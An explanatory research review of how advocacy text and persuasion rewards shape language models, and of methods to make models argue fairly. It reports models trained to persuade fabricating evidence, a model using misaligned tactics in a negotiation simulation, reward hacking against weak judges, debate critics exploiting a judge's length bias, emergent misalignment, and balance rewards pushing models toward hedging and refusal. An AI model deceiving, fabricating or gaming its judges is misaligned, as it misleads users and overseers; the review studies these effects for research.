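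Some evidence suggests that gains from simulated training carry over to people. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. Simulated customers had preferred it 55.9% of the time. However, the participants could not check the pitches against the product descriptions, and the study did not measure whether they preferred the deceptive pitches. In large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, methods that made models more persuasive to people also tended to make the models less accurate, but the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people.

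The models were also small. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter version, which is still much smaller than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model can make a better honest case, so it has less to gain from inventing evidence, but it could also invent evidence that is harder to detect. Wei and colleagues cite a business simulation in which Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, used misaligned tactics to get lower prices from suppliers. The simulation shows that capable models can mislead in a negotiation, but not that training to persuade was the cause.

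### How much is due to the text, and how much to the reward

In the Old Bailey experiment, the reward caused the increase in deception. Fabricated claims rose from one per game to six, although the prosecutors did not study any lawyers' speeches. When the researchers added a penalty to the reward but kept the same cases and training method, misaligned tactics fell. Practice at arguing one side therefore does not make a model less honest when the reward penalises dishonesty.

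Text still affected the models' starting behaviour. The prosecutors already fabricated evidence about once per game, so training could reinforce the tactic, and their earlier training had taught them what a confession or an expert report looks like. Clean demonstrations, which are also text, made one model's starting behaviour 45% less misaligned and helped the larger model persuade better under a penalty.

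Training text can make a model willing to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues found that their Llama, even when modified to reduce refusals, would not follow an instruction to be more persuasive until they had trained it on conspiracy websites. Their later preference optimisation added almost nothing, and it could only choose between existing arguments. The Old Bailey reward scored new attempts, so it could reinforce inventions that appeared in no training text. Dalmiere and colleagues did not measure deception, so their result can't be compared with the sixfold rise in fabrication.

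No experiment yet shows what share of the fabrication comes from advocacy text and what share comes from rewarding persuasion. Measuring this would take at least four copies of one model, two trained on advocacy and two on neutral writing about the same subjects. One copy from each pair would then be rewarded for persuasion alone, and the other would also be penalised for fabrication. The two copies rewarded for persuasion alone would end up fabricating about equally often if advocacy text mattered mainly as a starting point, but the one trained on advocacy would still fabricate more if the text had a lasting effect.

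## Balancing and filtering advocacy text

Developers can balance the two sides of the advocacy in a training corpus or remove some of the text. They have done both with millions of documents, but they usually test the resulting models on general knowledge and reasoning, not on whether the models argue fairly.

### Four kinds of balance

"Balance" can mean at least four different things. Suppose a developer collects newspaper columns about the bus lane:

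| Kind of balance | What the developer checks | Columns that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equal documents | Each side has the same number of texts | 1,000 columns for the lane and 1,000 against it |
| Equal tokens | Each side has the same amount of text | 600,000 words for the lane and 600,000 against it |
| Equal strength | Each side's arguments move readers equally far | Columns for the lane raise support by 5 points, and columns against it lower support by 5 |
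| Both sides in each document | Every text gives both sides' main points and answers them | Every column reports the 8% and the 5%, and replies to the objections it rejects |

The two sides can have equal numbers of documents and tokens, and equally strong arguments, while every column is still one-sided. Each supporter could write 600 words about faster buses, and each opponent 600 equally convincing words about slower cars, without anyone mentioning the other side's figure. As in the mixture example, training on equal shares could remove a model's overall slant but leave each of its answers one-sided.

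A simple calculation tells the two problems apart. For each document, let f be the share of the main arguments for the lane that it mentions, and a the share of the main arguments against. Then:

d = f − a

If each side has five main arguments, a supporter's text that mentions four of its own side's arguments and none of the other side's has a d of 0.8, and an opponent's text that does the reverse has a d of −0.8. In a corpus with equal numbers of both, the average d is zero, which looks balanced. The average size of d, ignoring the sign, is 0.8, which shows that the documents are one-sided. A text with no arguments also has a d of zero, so the developer should look at f and a as well.

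The calculation needs a list of the main arguments. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) uses one to study which arguments appear in models' answers. A professional debater wrote the list, which has up to seven key points for each side of 28 topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. Developers could use the same kind of list to find which arguments appear in training documents.

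Giving each side equally many or equally strong arguments is not always fair. If the engineers had found that the lane slowed everyone down, a corpus balanced this way would misrepresent their report. A single document can handle this case better, because its writer can give most of the weight to one side and explain why the other side's arguments fail.

### Equal numbers of articles

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) balanced the corpus in *POLITICS* by number of articles. They collected 3,689,229 articles about American politics from 11 news outlets, ranging from Daily Kos on the left to Breitbart on the right. To stop some outlets from dominating, they cut the corpus to 2,331,552 articles, with between 772,000 and 780,000 each from the left, the centre and the right.

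The amounts of text still differed. Multiplying each outlet's article count by its average article length gives about 557 million words from the left, 415 million from the centre and 482 million from the right. The labels also apply to whole outlets, so a plain report and an angry column from the same newspaper count equally towards its side.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues then grouped articles about the same story and used them to continue the pretraining of RoBERTa, a small model that fills in missing words. Part of the training used sets of three articles: an article from one side, another from the same side about the same story, and one about that story from the opposite side. The model represents each article as a list of numbers, so it is possible to measure the distance between any two. The penalty was:

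penalty = max(0, distance to same side − distance to opposite side + margin)

The penalty reaches zero once the opposing article is further away than the one from the same side by at least the margin. The model therefore learned to distinguish rival accounts of an event rather than combine them. It beat all three comparison models on 8 of 11 tests of recognising a writer's ideology or stance. None of these tests involved writing an argument, so the results don't show that equal numbers of articles make a model argue more fairly.

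When one side has too few texts, researchers can also generate more. *Winning with Less for Low Resource Languages* (2025) describes a corpus used to train programs that identify the parts of an argument, with 451 supporting units and only 125 opposing ones. For one version of the experiment, language models wrote enough new units to bring each side to 665. As a result, models had written 81% of the opposing units but only 32% of the supporting ones. A program trained on this expanded corpus could partly learn to associate opposition with a model's writing style.

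### Training on opposing pairs

Since debate datasets label cards by side, a developer could pair each card with a reply as well as including equal numbers from each side. The developer would need to join each pair into one document, because the model learns to predict separate documents independently. Predicting the reply with the card as context may teach the model that objections follow claims. But both texts would come from advocates who don't try to weigh the evidence, and the reply might be no more accurate than the card.

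The closest recent experiments use opposing material in other ways. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses arguments for and against 1,000 claims to train a component that scores arguments. Phan and colleagues instead trained a model to write more even-handed answers.

For each political topic, Phan and colleagues generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning sample answer. The model being trained, Qwen3-14B, then wrote its own answers, and a judge model placed each of them on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right) by comparing it with the two samples. The reward was:

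reward = balance score × helpfulness score

The balance score was highest at 3, the midpoint. Because the two scores were multiplied, a balanced answer that avoided the question earned little. For a second set of prompts, only helpfulness was rewarded. After training on about 500 prompts of each type, the model's score for consistent rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than those of any commercial model in the study. A different model graded the final answers, so the gains do not just reflect one judge's preferences.

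Phan and colleagues report that rewarding balance alone pushes a model towards hedging and refusal, and that rewarding helpfulness alone makes it adopt whatever position it is prompted to take. Their method also treats the midpoint between the two samples as the fairest answer. That assumption is reasonable for a dispute about values, but on a factual question where one side is mostly right, the method would reward the model for moving away from the truth.

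### Removing propaganda

Some developers remove advocacy instead. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They wanted to keep Russian state propaganda out of the training data because, they argue, it spreads falsehoods on the public web that then get into language models.

They first excluded websites on blacklists of propaganda sources, many of which are illegal to distribute in the European Union. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They then dropped the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

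The clusters depend on subject, not on which side the writer takes. An independent Russian journalist's article against the invasion of Ukraine would probably share a cluster with a state broadcaster's article defending it, and the filter would remove both. Blacklists are more precise but miss copies on other sites, which is where Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state-media wording they searched for. If Russian propaganda spreads similarly, a blacklist would miss most copies. The cluster filter catches only copies in Russian.

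Bergmanis and colleagues report TildeOpen's results on benchmarks of grammar, reading comprehension, knowledge and reasoning. It came first among four models of similar size on grammar and reading, but these benchmarks do not measure whether the filter makes it repeat less propaganda. A direct test would be to train a smaller model with and without the filter, then ask both versions questions in Russian about subjects such as Crimea.

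Removing one side's text can also create a slant. If a developer removed the transport campaign from the mixture example and kept the drivers' club, the share of answers in favour of bus lanes would fall from 68% to 5%. A developer can still remove falsehoods, but one who objects to one-sidedness needs a rule that applies to both sides.

### Reweighting topics and formats

A developer can also change the proportions of different kinds of text without judging any single document. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of topics and another 512 on different mixtures of formats. From the results, they estimated which mixture of each kind would do best on two benchmarks, MMLU, which consists of exam questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They then combined the two recommended mixtures, trained models with about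 1.4 billion parameters on the result and tested them on nine tasks:

| Starting corpus | Average score | Average score after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Without a quality filter | 51.6% | 54.6% |
| With FineWeb-Edu | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| With DCLM-fasttext | 55.1% | 56.1% |

The recommended mixture contained much less promotion than the original corpus. Product pages fell by more than half to 5.3% of the text, news and press releases from organisations fell to 0.6%, and spam and ads fell to almost nothing. The category that includes editorials shrank to 4.5%, although political text rose slightly to 9.1%. The shares of tutorials and academic writing also rose about sixfold, so the higher scores can't simply be credited to the reduction in advertisements.

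All nine tasks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning or common sense. None measures how fairly a model argues, so a model could improve on all nine and still give a one-sided answer to the bus-lane question.

The best mixture also depends heavily on the benchmark. Science and technology made up 26.3% of the recommended mixture when Wettig and colleagues optimised for MMLU alone, but only 2.3% when they optimised for HellaSwag alone. A researcher could therefore use the same method to optimise for a test of fairness. The tiny models could not write a useful answer about a bus lane, so the researcher could instead measure whether they give a higher probability to a fair answer than to a one-sided one of the same length.

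### The case for hearing both sides

Defenders of adversarial settings often argue that opposing advocates together serve the truth, even though neither of them is trying to be fair. If they are right, a corpus with enough advocacy from both sides might need no other correction. The argument has four premises:

1. The advocates are equally skilled.
2. They have access to the same evidence.
3. The judge can recognise a good objection and is not swayed by irrelevant features of a speech.
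4. When the advocates are evenly matched, a true claim is easier to defend than a false one.

If these premises hold, a judge who hears both sides will tend to reach the truth, but any of them can fail. The shopkeepers may be able to afford a better lawyer than the city, the bus company may keep its passenger data private, and the judge may favour whoever sounds more confident. The fourth premise is doubtful whenever the truth is complicated. It takes a few words to say that buses are 8% faster and several minutes to explain why the overall effect is still uncertain.

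The argument also has a gap when applied to training data, because pretraining has no judge to decide which advocate was right. Judicial opinions at least contain a verdict and the reasons for it, but debate cards do not. Even if opposing advocates reliably led judges to the truth, a model trained only on the advocates' speeches would have no examples of judges reaching it.

### Experiments on AI debate

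The judge's part of the argument is easier to test. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right.

Early results on debate were mixed, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not see. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains or none when nothing was hidden from the judge. Some of the benefit in Khan's study probably came from the debaters finding relevant evidence rather than from testing each other's reasoning.

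Two later experiments compared debate with a single adviser, which argued for the true answer in half of the sessions and the false one in the rest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. The advisers and debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half of their judges began with a false belief about the subject.

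| Experiment | Judges' accuracy before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |

A single one-sided adviser can talk many people out of a correct answer. When the adviser in Rahman and colleagues' study argued for the false answer to people who had started with the true one, only 49.3% of them kept it. Debate made this less common. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debate sessions ended with a switch from the right answer to the wrong one, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser.

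The gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment is larger but harder to interpret. The debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, while the adviser group started close to it, so the debate group had more room to improve. Its final accuracy of 57.6% was not far above chance. The two experiments give fairly good evidence that hearing two advocates is better than hearing one, but much weaker evidence that hearing two is enough to find the truth.

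*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested the premise about the judge. Each of the 369 participants read a debate about a detective mystery, in which one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both models had the whole story and were told not to invent facts. In most of the debates, one model used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or logical fallacies.

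These styles moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effect was about the same for all four styles, though the study was too small to confirm it for any one of them. The study kept only manipulations that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have less influence.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four mysteries, each with a fixed speaking order, so the truthful side may have had an easier case in the two where it spoke first. Whatever the reason for the gap, overall accuracy was close to chance, even though the debaters were evenly matched and had the same evidence.

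### AI judges and training with an opponent

AI judges benefit from debate less reliably than people do. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. But Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Experiments by Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps an AI judge when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the experiments, a model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. Both conditions held in those three,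 but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement. The critic was free to agree, which made it more like a reviewer than an advocate. This suggests that a competent objection placed next to a claim may be more useful than a long debate between two committed sides, at least when the judge can check the answer.

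A critic can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and received a reward r, the share of the judge's votes in its favour. It gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was:

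critic's reward = 1 − r

The critic could gain as much by exposing a mistake as the writer gained by fooling the judge with it. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%. Accuracy also stayed at its peak for longer, which matters more in practice because a developer without the answers cannot tell when to stop training.

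The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

The Old Bailey prosecutors learned to invent evidence in trials without a defence lawyer. An opponent who could read the case file and was rewarded for exposing invented evidence might have the same effect as a penalty on deceptive tactics, without a separate auditor. However, this may work less well in disputes that, unlike mathematics problems, have no single correct answer. In a dispute about a bus lane, for example, a critic might expose an invented survey but still have no reason to mention facts that hurt its own side.

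### What a model might lose

Filtering out advocacy text may make a model worse at recognising sales pitches and campaign speeches, and at helping someone answer them. It could also remove facts from the training data, because people often publish the best evidence for a position only when they are arguing for it. If the shopkeepers' brief is the only document that explains how the lane affects deliveries, removing the brief removes that information as well.

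Some indirect evidence suggests that exposure to advocacy text helps models recognise which side a text is on. After extra training on partisan news, Liu, Zhang and colleagues' model was about 10% better than the original RoBERTa at recognising ideology and stance in long documents. That training also taught the model to separate the two sides, so some of the improvement may come from the method and not from the text. Fine-tuning on 10,000 debate cards similarly helped Roush and colleagues' model tell affirmative cards from negative ones.

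The same figures suggest that a model may not need much advocacy text. 10,000 cards of about 500 words each come to roughly 5 million words. The web corpus that Wettig and colleagues studied contained about 27 billion tokens of product pages, spam and ads before quality filtering. A filter that removed nine-tenths of them would leave 2.7 billion. A filter would have to be almost perfect to make examples of common kinds of advocacy scarce.

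A model is more likely to lose the ability to recognize a kind of advocacy if that kind is rare and the developer removes almost all of it. TildeOpen's filter removes whole subjects in one language, so this loss would probably appear first with Russian propaganda about the war. A developer could check by giving the same propaganda article to versions of a model trained with and without the filter, then asking each to identify whose case the article makes, what it leaves out and how an informed opponent would reply. If the version trained with the filter repeated fewer of the article's claims but also identified fewer of its omissions, the developer would have to decide which matters more to the model's users.

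## Labelling sources and training models to argue fairly

A developer can keep advocacy text and label it instead of removing it, so that the model learns to write briefs without answering questions that way by default. Later training can reward answers that treat both sides fairly.

### Conditioning on source

A label gives the model some of what a juror knows about the lawyer who is speaking. The method has four steps:

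1. The developer puts a label at the head of each document, such as "party's brief", "advertisement" or "library summary".
2. The model learns to predict the document's words with the label in view. The training penalty covers only the document, so the model doesn't have to predict the label.
3. Near the end of training, the developer leaves the labels off, so that the model also works without them.
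4. When someone asks a question, the developer adds the label of the kind of text the answer should resemble, such as "library summary".

Suppose 95% of the documents about bus lanes argue for one side and 5% are neutral summaries. A model that reproduces these proportions will answer like an advocate 95% of the time. If it learns to follow the labels perfectly, then:

P(one-sided | question) = 0.95

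P(one-sided | question, "party's brief") ≈ 1

P(one-sided | question, "library summary") ≈ 0

In this way, labels could separate a model's ability to argue a side from its disposition to do so. The model still learns to write briefs from the briefs in its training data, but they no longer dominate its answers under the neutral label. The corpus must include some neutral text with that label.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested the method using domain names as labels. For the first 90% of training, they put the source site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the start of every document. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model trained without the labels averaged 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240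 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The researchers ran each version only once.

The labels also affected what the model wrote. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model several times less likely to write toxic text than an ordinary model with no label. The training pages came from general web crawls, which include advertising and opinion. Using Wikipedia's address was the closest these tests came to asking for neutral text, but they did not measure whether the answers mentioned more of the other side's arguments.

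A model trained without the unlabelled final stage did badly when the label was missing. It scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 44.1% for the model trained with that stage. But if the unlabelled text contains the usual share of advocacy, the final stage may teach the model to answer unlabelled questions like an advocate again. A developer might avoid this by using only even-handed text in that stage, which Gao and colleagues had no reason to try.

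In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses as labels needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while labels for quality, topic and format gave no noticeable speed-up. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels sped up learning but coarse ones did not, and that combining two helpful labels gave no further benefit. "Advertisement" is a coarse label, but it is meant to keep one kind of writing apart from another, and it might do that without speeding up learning.

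Training with labels can also make a model worse at handling unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, so the researchers knew the hidden properties of every document. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring those properties from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. A model that has always seen advertisements under a label might fail to recognise "Now 8% faster" as advertising when a user pastes it in alone.

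### Inoculation prompting

A related method works during fine-tuning. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that openly requests the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this with two harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to short mathematics questions and tested it on unrelated requests, without the added instruction:

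| Training answers | Added instruction | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| In Spanish and in capitals | None | Spanish, in capitals |
| In Spanish and in capitals | "You always speak in Spanish" | English, often in capitals |
| In Spanish and in capitals | "You always capitalize your responses" | Spanish, with almost no capitals |
| Half in Spanish, half in French | None | Spanish about 60% of the time, French about 40% |
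| Half in Spanish, half in French | "You always speak in Spanish", on the Spanish half only | French |

They attribute this to the instruction making the trait less surprising. If the prompt already includes an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model can predict a Spanish answer without changing its general habits, so training changes those habits less. In support of this, only instructions that described the trait worked, while a placebo with similar wording did not.

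The method also helped with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaves on other subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour. But the models still produced the narrow behaviour they were trained on, perhaps because the instruction did not mention it. An instruction for advocacy text should therefore mention that unfavourable points are left out, for example "You argue for one side and leave out whatever hurts it".

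A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained a model with feedback that favoured playful and brief answers. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts but hardly any briefer. In some other cases, the trait requested in the prompt fell below its starting level. A similar effect could leave a model trained on legal briefs struggling to argue firmly for anyone.

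None of these experiments tried to inoculate a model against one-sided argument. One-sidedness may be harder to separate from skill in arguing than Spanish is from capitals. "Bus lanes cut travel times" is persuasive partly because it leaves out the drivers. Even in the simple test, asking GPT-4.1 for Spanish weakened its learning of capitals, though this did not happen with a smaller model.

Chang and colleagues' fine-tuning made a small model argue unasked for harmless opinions more often. A researcher could test inoculation at little cost by repeating this fine-tuning twice, once with an added instruction that requests one-sided argument and once with a placebo instruction. If inoculation worked, the model trained with the request would argue unasked no more often than before training, and its arguments on request would improve as much as those of the model trained with the placebo.

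### Training for a neutral point of view

Labels and inoculation are meant to stop a habit from spreading. Developers can also use later training to teach the habit they want. In supervised fine-tuning, they might pair the question "Should the city keep the bus lane?" with an answer that puts the drivers' case in words drivers would accept as their own, does the same for the passengers, and then states what the engineers could not settle. An advocate, by contrast, often states a weak version of the other side's case because it is easier to answer.

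Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a similar standard, which it calls the Ideological Turing Test. Claude should be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support.

Another goal is to train models to write from a neutral point of view, Wikipedia's term for its rule that articles cover the significant views on a subject in proportion to their support in reliable sources. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to give such answers. Its dataset separates subjects such as abortion, fracking and school uniforms from subjects outside the training distribution, such as nuclear energy and gerrymandering. This matters because a model could memorise a balanced answer about fracking without learning to be fair about anything else.

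Anthropic's main method is character training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written traits. One trait is to answer so that no one could identify the model as conservative or liberal. The consumer app reinforces this training with instructions in its system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation begins. Anthropic does not compare models with and without character training, so its results can't show how much the training contributes.

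The traits and the tests also treat advocacy differently. One trait is that the model does not write rhetoric for political advertisements or propaganda. But Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) counts creating campaign content as a legitimate request, and Claude is supposed to give the best case for most viewpoints when asked. A developer has to decide whether fairness training should limit everything a model argues or only what it argues without being asked.

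### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure fairness

Anthropic's test sends a model pairs of requests about the same issue from opposed political positions. There are 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks range from persuasive essays and funny stories to evaluating evidence. A Claude model grades each pair for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence in both answers. It also records whether an answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused. These were some of the results in November 2025:

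| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%.

A model can score high on even-handedness without covering both sides in each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, but about two-thirds of its answers did not acknowledge an opposing view. That may be fine in a persuasive essay, where the user asked for one side, but it would be a fault in an evaluation of the evidence. The averages combine both kinds of task, so they mix the ability to argue either side equally well with the tendency to mention both.

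Claude was grading its own company's models, so Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as a grader. The two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Graders can agree and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

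Scores have since risen close to the maximum. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position. It shows that Mythos 5.1 became more even-handed when asked to advocate, but it is weak evidence of how the model answers ordinary questions. In the consumer app, though, Fable 5.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other recent Claude model.

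The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from an automated news site, reports that in October Anthropic gave the newer models Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scores of 99% for even-handedness. The site tested two of them on 36 mirror-prompt pairs, and a judge model from another company passed 34 to 36 pairs. A test that small can't confirm the 99% figure, because 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 82% to 98%.

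OpenAI's test pays more attention to what an answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, with five wordings for each of 100 topics, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias, on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
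- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing without a good reason

Uneven coverage counts as a fault only if several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for one side. This criterion comes close to testing the model's disposition, because it does not count advocacy written on request as a fault.

The worst bias scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models did well on neutral questions. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal wording had the strongest effect. When bias appeared, uneven coverage was among its three most common forms.

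OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses aren't about politics, so the rate among political ones must be higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude concern politics, policy and social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, fewer than about 1 in 575 political responses would show signs of bias, which is still a low rate if the grader detects most of the bias.

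Neither company's test compares answers with a source, as counting the engineers' missing findings would. Outsiders' tests have also found slants that these methods can miss. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same questions in their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations turned on and off. In preliminary results, memory moved answers towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised rather than from their sources or tone. A test that sends single questions from a blank account would not detect this slant.

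Forcing a model to choose produces much more lopsided results. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a study by Convovo, a design and research studio. When told to name one candidate without hedging, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Such figures can also exaggerate a slight lean, as in the mixture example, but they do suggest that a model can write balanced answers and still have a slant.

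### When the labels are wrong

Labelling depends on knowing which texts are advocacy. Suppose a program labels 1,000 documents about bus lanes, of which 950 are one-sided and 50 are neutral, and is right 90% of the time about each kind. It would label 45 neutral documents and 95 one-sided ones as neutral. About 68% of the documents labelled neutral would then be advocacy, and a model trained on these labels would learn to write neutral answers from them.

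The developer could reserve the neutral label for a short list of trusted reference works, but the model would then have fewer neutral examples to learn from. Web addresses are easy to obtain, but they identify a text's publisher, not its purpose. They also don't show where copied text originated, as with the Chinese state-media wording that Waight and colleagues found mostly outside known government and news sites.

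Labelling errors that mostly affect one side could be worse than random ones. In the language experiment, adding the instruction only to the Spanish half of the training data produced a model that spoke French. Similarly, if a developer labelled the transport campaign's leaflets as advocacy but treated the drivers' club as a neutral source, the model might learn to argue for the drivers by default.

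### False balance on a settled question

Fairness training could also make a model treat a weak case as though it were a strong one. Smoking is a good test, because scientists settled long ago that it causes lung cancer, while cigarette companies spent decades publishing text that said otherwise. In 1954 they bought advertisements in hundreds of American newspapers to say there was no proof. Suppose a user asks whether smoking causes lung cancer:

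| Rule for a fair answer | What the rule would require |
|---|---|
| Give each side equal space | As much text for the companies' case as for the scientists' |
| Aim for the midpoint between two opposed answers | A verdict that the question is still open |
| Give paired requests equally strong evidence | An equally well-supported essay for each side |
| Cover several views only where several are legitimate | A plain yes |
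| Weight views by their support in reliable sources | A plain yes, perhaps with a note on the history of the dispute |

The first three rules mislead the user, and the third also encourages a model to invent evidence for the side that has little. The last two rules have neither problem, so the objection rules out equal treatment as a general policy, but not fairness in proportion to the evidence.

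Both companies' principles allow for this. Anthropic asks Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to be accurate about everything. OpenAI's condition about legitimate views has a similar effect. But Anthropic's even-handedness score rewards similar strength of evidence in both answers. It would penalise an honest model on a pair of requests about a settled fact, so it makes sense only for issues that are really in dispute.

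A fair answer can state the strongest opposing case without creating false balance if it also explains why that case fails. In the 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some inherited trait might make people both smoke and develop cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues noted in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. For a hidden trait to explain all of that difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a trait. A reader who has seen both the objection and the reply is better prepared to answer a sceptic than one who has seen only the conclusion.

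Somebody still has to decide which questions are settled. The amount of text on each side is a poor guide, since an industry could make a settled question look open by continuing to publish. Source labels would help, because a developer could leave out documents marked as advertising when judging whether experts disagree. Many questions also have both a settled part and an open part. The sensitive subjects in the neutral point-of-view dataset include alternative medicine and the teaching of creationism. Biologists do not doubt that humans evolved, but what schools should teach is partly a political matter. A good answer would state the biology plainly and give both sides of the policy debate.

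### Fair by default, partisan on request

A model that argues fairly by default can still write advocacy when someone requests it. Conditioning on source is designed to preserve this ability, and inoculation does not reliably remove it. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts, such as "You write insecure code", still brought out wider misbehaviour in the inoculated models. A councillor who asks for a speech in favour of the bus lane knows it will leave out the drivers' objections, but its audience may not.

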